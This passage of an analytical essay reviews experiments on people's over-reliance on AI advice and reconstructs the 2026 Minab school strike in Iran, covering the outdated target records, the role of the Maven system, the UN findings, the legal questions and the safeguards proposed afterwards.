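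*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task closer to targeting. It gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and people could change their answer. After hearing from the AI, those who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a middling background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most.

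People with a little knowledge therefore seem to rely on the advice most, but changing an answer is not always a mistake. In the practice rounds people got 2.65 out of 5 right on average, barely better than chance, so most of them had good reason to want help. They couldn't know that the researchers had set the advice to be right only about half the time.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about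 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

This is good evidence that future officers are not especially gullible, but weaker evidence that training is the reason, because the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, with 77 per cent correct in practice compared with 52 per cent. The researchers adjusted for this, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. They also could not test errors of omission, because people who received no advice in a round had no chance to change their answer. Those errors matter most when a target record is outdated, because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to check it.

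### Whether people could see for themselves

Some other experiments have found far more reliance than this, and others have found none. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people took part in simulated drone strikes. They saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image was then shown again without its mark, and they had to recall what the mark had been. A robot gave its opinion, and they answered again and decided whether to fire. The robot said it could be wrong, but not that its answers were random.

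When the robot disagreed with them, people reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. Those who reversed were no more confident afterwards, so they seem to have deferred to the robot without being convinced by it.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment with 81 Australian trainee officers. Each watched 12 video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels of the kind that object-detection software produces, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels did not detectably improve or worsen the trainees' decisions. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one.

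These experiments differ in whether people could check the advice for themselves. The Australians could see the rifle or the camera, and the cadets could compare a wing with a guide, but Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a mark they had seen for under a second. Officers reported spending 20 seconds on each name in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. That would be longer than the cadets had, but nobody can tell from a name whether a man is a militant.

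| Study | People | What they could check the advice against | Nearest job in targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Students | Instruments that were always right | Monitoring a system that raises alerts |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets | The aircraft, in the easier rounds | Checking a label on an image |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Volunteers | Only their memory | Approving a target from a summary |
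| Dobos and colleagues | Trainee officers | The video | Watching a person through a weapon's camera |

This should not be overstated, because the students in the first row had good evidence in front of them and still went wrong. People need both the evidence and a reason to look at it.

None of these experiments resembles the review of a fixed target over days or weeks, with a folder, a database and colleagues to consult. There is even less research on working analysts. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training helped 32 intelligence analysts tell real images from AI-generated ones, but that skill would not help them notice that a real photograph shows the wrong building. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), crime analysts often checked the software's suggestions with their usual methods. That is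 encouraging, though they may have had more time than a targeting cell in a war. Britain's College of Policing has sought at least 120 people with police or intelligence experience for a study of AI-assisted judgement, but the study has no results so far.

Asking people how much they trust AI cannot replace testing whether they catch its errors. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants said they did not trust a robot's moral advice, and none mentioned following it blindly. Holbrook's participants, however, followed a robot's random advice more often than not.

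### Rejecting good advice

A good reviewer accepts a machine's correct advice much more often than its wrong advice, and people are often poor at this. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on questions where the AI model had low confidence, people adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Making people more suspicious in general would lead them to reject more correct answers as well as more errors, so a useful remedy has to widen the gap between the two rates.

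How often soldiers reject good advice is less clear than the West Point study suggests. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and they describe these as rounds in which the AI had contradicted the person's first answer. But they counted 516 rounds for the cadets, and the number of easier rounds with AI advice of any kind should have been about

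236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 524

The count therefore seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. If so, 45 per cent is much too high. The figures for following wrong advice do not have this problem, because they include only people who changed their answer.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of each fault. Software makes 1,000 yes-or-no judgements and gets 950 right. An analyst judging the same cases separately gets 700 right, and her mistakes are independent of the software's.

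| Software | Analyst | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 665 |
| Right | Wrong | 285 |
| Wrong | Right | 35 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 |

If she always defers to the software, 50 errors remain, compared with 300 if she always insists on her own answer. Deferring is a sensible habit, because the software is right in about nine out of ten disagreements. But if she instead sends all 320 disagreements for a check that settles them, only 15 errors remain. Her opinion is therefore useful even though it is usually worse than the software's, provided that she forms it separately and that disagreements lead to a check.

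### Remedies that researchers have tried

**Showing confidence.** Developers can display how sure the software is or how much testing it has had. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. The advice was right equally often in both conditions, so the cadets were responding to a description that had no bearing on accuracy, though Kahn and colleagues see the difference as well-calibrated trust. A confidence figure will help if it matches the software's actual accuracy. The Air Force software's stated confidence far exceeded its accuracy, so it would have misled readers who paid attention to the figure more than those who ignored it.

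Showing reviewers the software's reasons may not help them catch its errors, because a fluent explanation is persuasive even when the advice is wrong. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people accept advice more often, whether or not it was correct.

People have done better when shown the evidence without the machine's verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with different kinds of help from an AI. When they saw only the search results and the evidence the AI had selected, their accuracy on claims it would have judged correctly was 79 per cent, compared with 71 per cent without help. On claims it would have got wrong, their accuracy was 64 per cent, compared with 62 without help. Other kinds of help led people to rely on the AI too much. The equivalent in targeting would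 be to show an analyst the dated images of a building before telling her that the software has classified it as a barracks.

Asking people for their own judgement before they see the machine's may reduce over-reliance, but *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a paper on face matching, describes the evidence as preliminary. This step is not enough by itself. Holbrook's participants all committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most then changed it when the robot disagreed.

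A person's first judgement can also be wrong in the same direction as the machine's. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* describes 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, then saw an AI estimate. They gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates that matched their own initial errors. An analyst who already thinks a building is a barracks would likewise take a matching answer from the software as confirmation. Recording her first answer is still useful because it lets someone else see where she and the software differed.

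In another flight experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who were taught about automation bias made fewer errors of commission (following wrong automated advice) but just as many errors of omission (missing problems the automation didn't flag). Two-person crews in the same experiment did no better than people working alone.

Simple warnings have less effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people sorted samples by the proportion of dark and light cells, and the AI was wrong about one type of sample. People working without the AI made errors on 4 per cent of those samples. People using it made errors on 35 per cent, or 32 per cent if they had first read a warning. A second phase tested how far people had picked up the AI's mistake, and the warned group's error rate was 15 per cent, against 24 per cent for the unwarned group. The warning seems to have done more to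 stop people learning the AI's mistake than to stop them accepting it at the time.

Practice with real failures looks more promising than a lecture. In an experiment published in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some people to a diagnostic aid's mistakes during training. They later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely.

**Planting known errors.** A supervisor can deliberately insert mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage and then reveals them to the screener. The method is worth trying because people overlook things they rarely meet. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer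 whose software is nearly always right is also looking for something rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made more such oversights with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Planted errors would also give commanders a measured catch rate, which they now lack. But the rate would apply only to mistakes like the planted ones. If all the planted errors are visible in the folder, the rate will overstate how many real mistakes reviewers catch, because some real mistakes are not visible there. Putting false targets into a live system is also dangerous, so staff would have to be certain of removing each one before it reached a ship or an aircraft. There appears to be no public test of the method with military targets.

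### When the evidence itself is wrong

All these remedies make a reviewer check the information she is given more carefully. That might have been enough on the Vincennes, where a sailor who reread the altitude would have seen that the aircraft was climbing. It would not have helped a Patriot operator, because a second look would have shown the same false missile.

The reason is the one behind the earlier arithmetic about Belgrade, but it holds for a single reviewer too. As with the car in Kabul, evidence can change the odds only if it would look different were the claim false. Take the building beside the naval base, and suppose that 1 in 200 buildings coded as barracks has in fact become a school, which makes the odds 1 to 199. The software reads the database and reports a barracks. The folder says barracks too, because staff copied it from the same database. Both would say this whether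 or not pupils now sat inside, so neither is any more likely in one case than in the other:

1/199 × 1 = 1/199

Rest, training on automation bias and repeated readings of the target folder do not improve the reviewer's odds of catching the error. If she rejects targets on instinct, she will reject good ones as readily as bad ones.

Now give her a recent satellite image with what looks like a marked-out playground. If such markings would appear at 60 per cent of schools and at 1 per cent of barracks, they are 60 times as likely at a school:

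1/199 × 60 = 60/199, or a 23 per cent chance

The building is still probably a barracks, but the identification is far too doubtful to justify bombing it. To discover this, she needed someone to take the picture and show it to her, but she did not need to become cleverer or more suspicious.

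## The Minab school strike of 2026

The hypothetical barracks beside a naval base has a real counterpart in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school occupied a two-storey block that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy. American Tomahawk missiles destroyed the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Boys used the ground floor and girls the floor above, though news reports usually call it a girls' school.

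The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its report by late November 2026. Almost everything the public knows about the American side comes from anonymous officials, who contradict each other on some points. By their accounts, an analyst noticed years earlier that the site had changed but had no power to stop a strike. The officials also said that senior commanders learned before the war that many of their records were too old to trust, but went ahead.

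### A base building becomes a school

Satellite images show roughly when the school was separated from the base. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall between them to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. Just Security gives a wider range for the separation, 2013 to 2016, and lists other signs of a school: the removal of the watchtowers, a sports field on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. A lawyer for the victims' families told a court in Tehran that the school had operated since September 2015, according to Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*.

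The school had been online for years, and anyone who searched for it could have found it. Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. The Post adds that it may still have had ties to the IRGC navy. Such ties would not have made it a lawful target, because it would still have been a school even if it was run for sailors' children.

A person familiar with the process told the Post that either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff was probably responsible for this site's record. If insiders are unsure which, each organisation may have assumed that the other was checking. Many DIA analysts worked inside Central Command, and the same person thought the number of targets could have overwhelmed them.

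Officials also disagree about how the building was listed. Just Security, relying on the New York Times, reports that the DIA's code still marked it as part of the naval base. One of the Post's sources said it was listed as a factory and was already an approved target. Another knew of an arms depot in the area but could not say whether officials had confused the school with it. The differences matter for finding out who made the mistake, but none of these labels would have put the building on a no-strike list.

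### The note of 2019

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. According to The Decoder, which summarises the Los Angeles Times, the tool was not linked to the official target database, so the observation never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its record.

The note could have mattered a great deal, because it recorded the kind of change that should prompt a second vetting. But no public account establishes whether the analyst also proposed correcting the official record. The Chinese embassy's correct address had been lost in much the same way before the Belgrade bombing.

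In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded" and that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target. He asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what happens to the target after they do. He describes the concerns as "ignored", which suggests that someone in authority read them. If the press accounts are right, the people who kept approving the target never saw the concerns, which would require a different remedy than if they had ignored them.

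The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, according to The Decoder, which would date them to about 2019. By then the wall had stood for roughly four years and the play area for two. If that date is right, reviewers had pictures of a separate building with its own entrances, but its label was outdated. Still, they would have needed to compare the pictures with an older one without the wall to recognize its significance. Albergotti's sources call the changes subtle and say it is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison.

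The analyst's note appears in the Los Angeles Times, Bloomberg's investigation and Kaine's letter, but these may not be independent sources. Kaine cites public reporting, and the Los Angeles Times article may have originated with Bloomberg, since The Decoder's summary of it mentions the DIA's reply to Bloomberg. The story of the note is plausible and the DIA has not denied it, but it may depend on a few officials who all know about the note from the same unpublished investigation.

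### An old database and its late replacement

The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its contents by hand. The DIA plans to replace it with an automated system called MARS (Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System), but the change is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The analyst in 2019 was therefore probably not careless, since anything typed into an unconnected tool would have stayed there.

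The problem had occurred in earlier wars. In the mid-2010s, some American target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson said in general terms that the agency's analysts did thorough work.

Connecting the databases would have delivered the note, but someone would still have had to read it and change the record. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Counterterrorism crews mostly followed people and vehicles, which gave them little practice in keeping files on fixed buildings. Shanahan still said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its own intelligence.

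### Warnings, and a thousand targets in a few days

In July 2026 CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about the target list before the war. According to Common Dreams, three sources said the commanders received messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the three said the commanders went ahead out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the list. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, called the decision "inexcusable".

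On this account, the commanders could hold up an attack, unlike the screeners in Uruzgan or the officer who doubted the Belgrade target, and they had a reason to. But as far as public accounts show, the warnings concerned the age of the records and did not name the school. A commander who read them would have known that some of the targets were probably wrong without knowing which.

Bloomberg's sources blame the schedule, according to a summary of its investigation in The New Indian Express. The summary reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, and that staff then had days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. The administration also wanted an overwhelming opening attack. These pressures help to explain why nobody vetted the old records again in February, but not why the records were wrong. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United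 States had spent decades building target lists for a war with Iran, and that he would be surprised if this site had not already been on one. Staff added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks before the war, and the Post could not establish whether the school was among them.

Full vetting of such a list was clearly impossible in a few days, since even expedited sessions could have taken 100 days one after another. A quicker check might have been possible. Suppose that an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a recent image of a fixed site with the description in its record:

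1,000 targets × 10 minutes / 20 analysts = 500 minutes each

That is a little over eight hours. The ten-minute figure is a guess, and analysts were busy with other work. The check would also miss a change of use that left a building looking the same, but this school had a play area and a sports field outside.

Reviewers mostly checked the site against what they already believed about it. According to Bloomberg's sources, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all handled the target, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. Central Command's civilian-harm team, by then down to one person, did not review it. Israeli intelligence had supplied many of the locations for the campaign and might have offered a separate source, but two Israeli officials told the Post that nobody cross-checked this target with the Israeli military.

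### The morning of 28 February

The bombing of Iran had been under way for at least an hour when missiles hit the school. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and staff were sending children home because the war had started. Many parents had half an hour's notice or less.

The provincial governor put the attack at about 10.45, but later testimony suggests it happened after 11.15. Airwars (2026) quotes an injured teacher, Fooziyeh Zakeri, who was in the schoolyard with her class at about 11.16 when the first missile hit the steps. A father told the Post he arrived at about 11.20 and was waiting at the door. The New York Times found that the first social media posts appeared shortly after 11.30. The later time is more likely, because it comes from people who were there and fits the timing of the posts.

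Accounts of the number of missiles also vary. According to Hindustan Times, Bloomberg's sources say two Tomahawks hit the school. Airwars records at least two, while Just Security and Iran's education ministry say three. The father heard three or four explosions. American missiles were also hitting the base next door, so witnesses may have counted missiles that did not hit the school.

The time between the missiles matters more than their number. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion the principal moved pupils into the prayer room and telephoned their parents, and that the second missile then hit the room. Just Security asks whether American officers knew the result of the first strike before they released the next missile. But Zakeri recalled less than a minute between the explosions, a pupil recalled a few seconds, and the father recalled five or ten seconds. The calls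 to parents also seem to have started before the first explosion, when the school closed. If these witnesses are right, nobody had time to assess the first explosion, and the last chance to stop the attack came before the missiles were launched.

Counts of the dead have moved a good deal:

| Source of the count | Children | Total dead |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as the Post reported in March | "Many" | At least 175 |
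| Iranian state media, as CNN reported in July | 168 | 182 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 120 pupils | 156 |
| Airwars, updated in October | 123 | At least 157 |

CNN's figure of 168 children may be a misreading, because other outlets give 168 as the total death toll. The prosecutor said in April that detailed investigation had reduced that total to 156: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. This reduction is more credible because Iranian officials had reason to prefer a higher number. Airwars has a name for each of the 157 deaths it counts, although its record also gives a minimum of 152, apparently from an earlier stage of the work. The best-supported total is about 156 or 157. Iran's Press TV was still using 168 in November, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike*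 (2026).

### What Maven did, and what staff expected of it

The Post reported that American staff planning the campaign used the Maven Smart System to suggest targets, produce coordinates and rank them. Admiral Cooper of Central Command said in March that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". These accounts describe the campaign as a whole, and no public account establishes that the school building came from Maven rather than from an older list.

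Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people who knew parts of the campaign, blame the analysts who build target lists. Their account fits what is known about the record, because the military label is older than Maven. But they spoke in March, when the investigation had hardly begun, and the former officials described how such targets usually pass through review, not how this one did.

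Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the investigation or knew its findings, said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI and had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since built tools to recheck the intelligence behind targets.

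Both positions could be true, since people may have made the original mistake and then missed it because they thought the software was checking for it. If Palantir is right that finding such faults was not its job, staff were relying on a check that nobody had promised to make. Similarly, the students in the flight simulator relied on a computer to monitor the instruments, but it did not report everything. A lack of warnings is reassuring only if someone has confirmed that the software can detect these faults.

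Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, argues that platforms such as Maven can flag the age of data and prompt further checks, and that failing to set them up properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. It is not publicly known whether Central Command's version had this function switched on. However, CNN reported that warnings did reach commanders. Perhaps junior staff saw no flag on this site while their superiors saw a general warning about the list. If so, commanders might have bypassed a better alert from Maven as well.

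Just Security raises another possibility, that software gave the old label "a false aura of analytical confidence", which would explain why confidence stayed so high. But the reviewers of the Belgrade target were just as confident without such software, and no official has said that Maven made anyone more confident about the Minab target.

Less is known about Claude's part. Albergotti describes its work in Maven as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder goes further, reporting that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Post attributes the suggestions to Maven, which it describes as powered in part by Claude. This wording is safer because other parts of the system can rank and locate targets. Bo, citing the New York Times, writes that staff did not necessarily use the Claude-powered tools for this attack and that the model was unlikely to be the main cause.

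Anthropic declined to comment to the Post. In its lawsuit against the administration, its lawyers wrote that the department had reportedly begun the attack on Iran with the company's tools, but they were citing press reports, so the filing is not independent confirmation. The evidence supports the conclusion that American forces used Claude in the campaign, but nobody has shown that anyone consulted it about the school. If someone had asked Claude to summarise the target folder, it would most likely have repeated the label, unless it could also search the tool that held the 2019 note.

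### A report that stayed with Central Command

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources. A CNN source said officials understood within days that the strike had resulted from "obviously old info". In public, President Trump suggested in March that Iran might have fired the Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that in May Cooper conceded only that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July, Trump told Fox News that he did not think "there can be a conclusive report".

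Staff completed the first two stages of the battle damage assessment within a week, with some help from the DIA. By early July nobody had ordered the third, an in-depth review by the DIA, whose analysts might have traced the error through their own agency's records. A US official told Cohen that an outside investigation had replaced the review and that the two could not run at the same time, but another of Cohen's sources said they could have.

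An unnamed general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April. Central Command then kept it. The US official said the report needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers, which is believable given how long the label had been wrong. But the command whose officers approved the target also controlled the report about them, much as General Campbell had decided which findings to accept after Kunduz.

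Sources told Cohen that only a handful of officers could see what the witnesses had said, although American forces were still attacking Iran. The people preparing new targets therefore could not learn from the interviews. There is no evidence that the restriction caused a later mistake, but it removed an easy way to prevent one, since even a one-page notice about records with old labels might have prompted staff to recheck their files.

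In June some senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted the Pentagon's report on the strike, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). About two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account, and Kaine set a 14 August deadline for answers to his questions. In October Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on.

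That answer could make one of the proposed remedies ineffective. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of its completion. If the department can keep describing the investigation as incomplete, the 30 days never begin. A deadline set for a fixed calendar date would be harder to avoid.

On 10 November, after the elections, the House voted 211 to 204 to refer a resolution impeaching Hegseth to a committee, which CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution* describes as effectively killing it. The resolution cited the cuts to civilian-harm staff before the school strike, among many other complaints about the war. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and could try again. They will also be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas, which may do more to bring out the report. A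 Pentagon memorandum of 3 March limited what members can see for themselves by ending support for congressional trips to Central Command's region unless Hegseth approves them personally, according to an Atlantic report summarised in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

### The UN mission's finding

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran is the only official body to have published findings. The UN Human Rights Council set it up in 2022, and its members are independent experts led by Sara Hossain, a Bangladeshi lawyer. On 17 September the mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

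The mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school itself, so they had neither strayed nor hit it as part of an attack on the base. It found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and saw no evidence of military use. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, summarises this as a finding that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". The phrase is accurate but could be misread as saying that American forces knew children were in the building, which the mission did not find.

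The UN mission found that the United States had acted recklessly. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission wrote that the United States acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It regarded the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target as more than negligence.

According to the same article, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not verified it properly. This fits poorly with the American accounts, because none of the officials who spoke to the Post, CNN or Bloomberg is reported to have mentioned a commander. Both explanations could be true if an outdated label made the building seem military and a new report made the strike seem urgent. But an attack on a person needs recent information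 about who is inside, so people would have had a stronger reason to look at the building that week. The Pentagon's report could resolve the discrepancy.

The Trump administration rejected the findings without discussing the evidence. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* quotes White House spokesperson Anna Kelly as saying that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes. The State Department said that the United States had left the council over its bias and gave the report no credibility. The charge of bias against Washington is hard to sustain for this mission, whose report also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity. A better objection would be that the mission had no access to American records or witnesses. This weakens any finding about what officers knew, but the United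 States could have reduced the problem by answering the letters.

### Is a failure to verify a war crime?

Whether the United States broke the law of war is much less disputed than whether anyone committed a crime. Just Security and Bo both see a breach of the duty to take precautions. A state can breach that duty through carelessness, but a war crime also requires a guilty state of mind in a particular person, and the two analyses differ on that point.

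Just Security bases its analysis on the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, which requires intent and knowledge for criminal responsibility. It isn't enough that officers should have known the target was a school, so the case falls well short if nobody who handled the target realised that it was one. Commanders could be held responsible for their subordinates' crimes, but this is also unlikely without evidence that someone specifically warned them that the target was mislabelled.

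Bo agrees that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Here the violation was so apparent, and the result so foreseeable, that she finds it difficult to argue that the officers did not at least accept the risk.

The weak point in Bo's argument is that although the school was obvious to anyone who looked, the people who approved the target apparently had not looked. Failing to look when they should have is negligence. It becomes recklessness if they knew nobody had checked the records they relied on. CNN's later report about the warnings is therefore the most important evidence in the legal dispute, and neither Bo nor Just Security took it into account. If commanders read that the targets needed re-vetting and approved them anyway, they knew about the risk. They still had no specific warning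 about the school, so their conduct would probably not meet Just Security's stricter test.

How large a risk they accepted depends on how one counts. Suppose that 200 targets on the list carried a warning about old intelligence, and that 1 in 50 of these had become civilian buildings. The chance that any one of them was civilian was 2 per cent. The chance that at least one was civilian was

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = 98%

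A defence lawyer would argue that a commander in a war may reasonably take a 2 per cent risk with a single target. A prosecutor would answer that the commander approved the whole list, which made hitting a civilian building almost certain. The figures are invented, but any long list of old records produces a similar gap between the risk for one target and the risk for the whole list. The rules on recklessness are mostly designed for a person deciding on one attack, and do not fit well when a commander approves hundreds together.

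The UN mission treats recklessness as enough, which puts it closer to the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia than to the Rome Statute. Its choice of offence is also debatable. "Indiscriminate" usually suggests scattered fire, but these missiles hit the building they were aimed at. The mission's view makes sense if the word also covers attacks whose planners took too little care to direct them at a military target, which is roughly Bo's definition.

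Just Security proposes a more modest charge, dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US military code. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but would not have to prove an intention to hit a school. The charge does not reach civilian officials, and it requires identifying a specific person whose job it was to correct the record. Because it is unclear whether that job belonged to the DIA or Central Command, each possible defendant could blame someone else.

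No court outside Iran has yet heard the evidence. The families' case opened in Tehran in November, and the United States did not appear. Iranian officials say they have also submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, and may go to the International Criminal Court. Neither Iran nor the United States belongs to that court. Iran could accept its jurisdiction over crimes on Iranian territory, but this could also expose Iranian officials to prosecution for the killing of protesters. American judges have been unwilling to review targeting decisions. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim by the owners of the al-Shifa factory in Khartoum, ruling that the choice of a military target was a political question that courts could not decide.

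## Ways to build independent challenge into AI-supported targeting

American courts won't review the choice of a target, so any challenge that could protect the people in a building has to come from inside the armed forces, before launch. Officials, companies and critics have suggested several checks since the Minab strike, and others are based on failures in earlier wars. The table describes what seems the most workable form of each.

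| Proposal | Errors it could catch | Main cost | Who could override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date on evidence | Old records of fixed sites | Valid targets drop off the list until someone looks again | The commander, in writing, one target at a time |
| Mandatory vetting | Wrong descriptions, if an agency has its own reporting | The agencies' time | The commander |
| Fresh images and public maps | Changes that show from above or in public listings | Satellite time and some false alarms | The commander, after seeing the result |
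| Software that looks for disqualifying evidence | Contradictions between the sources it can read | False alarms and secure computing | Whoever dismisses the flag |
| Reviewer who can delay an attack | Anything the reviewer has evidence of | Salaries and some lost opportunities | A more senior officer outside the command |
| Log of software outputs | None before a strike, repeated errors after it | Storage and legal exposure | Nobody, if an outside office keeps the log |
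| Compulsory pause after grave harm | Repeats of the same error | A slower campaign | The defense secretary or the president |

### Old records and new pictures

The Joint Chiefs of Staff already tell each command to set an age limit for the intelligence behind its targets. An expiry date would build that limit into the software, so that nobody could send a target for approval once its evidence was too old. The evidence's age should be counted from the date of the newest image or report that someone has compared with the target's description. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without updating its record, so if age had been counted from the last review, the record would have passed as recent in 2026. According to the New York Times, staff were using seven-year-old images, so any limit under seven years would have blocked the target.

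An expiry date would not have prevented the Belgrade strike, because the CIA's proposal was new, though wrong. It would also be easy to get around. A commander with 300 blocked targets on the eve of a war will want to release them all with one signature. Requiring a separate signature and reason for each target would slow the release and leave a record of who accepted which risk.

A rule could make vetting compulsory for fixed targets with old evidence and for buildings next to homes, schools or clinics, whether or not a commander doubted the record. The commander could still attack over an agency's objection, but would have to read it first. Extending the rule to every target would overwhelm the agencies and probably lead to blanket waivers.

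The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. The check is inexpensive and might well have worked in Minab, where the school appeared in Iranian business listings. It would also complement satellite images, which can show a playground but not a clinic in an ordinary office block.

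There are two practical objections. Typing a target into a commercial website could reveal interest in it, though staff can download map data in advance and search it offline. An enemy could also mislabel a command post as a clinic. A map entry should therefore prompt an analyst to examine the site, but should not remove the target by itself.

Defense One (2026) suggests that open sources probably become more valuable to Maven once a war has begun, when they might include social media. For an opening attack, the useful sources are school directories, business listings and local maps collected in peacetime. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the 2022 civilian-harm plan called for this kind of preparation, including real-time mapping of where civilians were.

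### What changed in Maven after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. A source quoted by Hindustan Times said the new tools look for "factors that would disqualify a target". Central Command has also added more open-source information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

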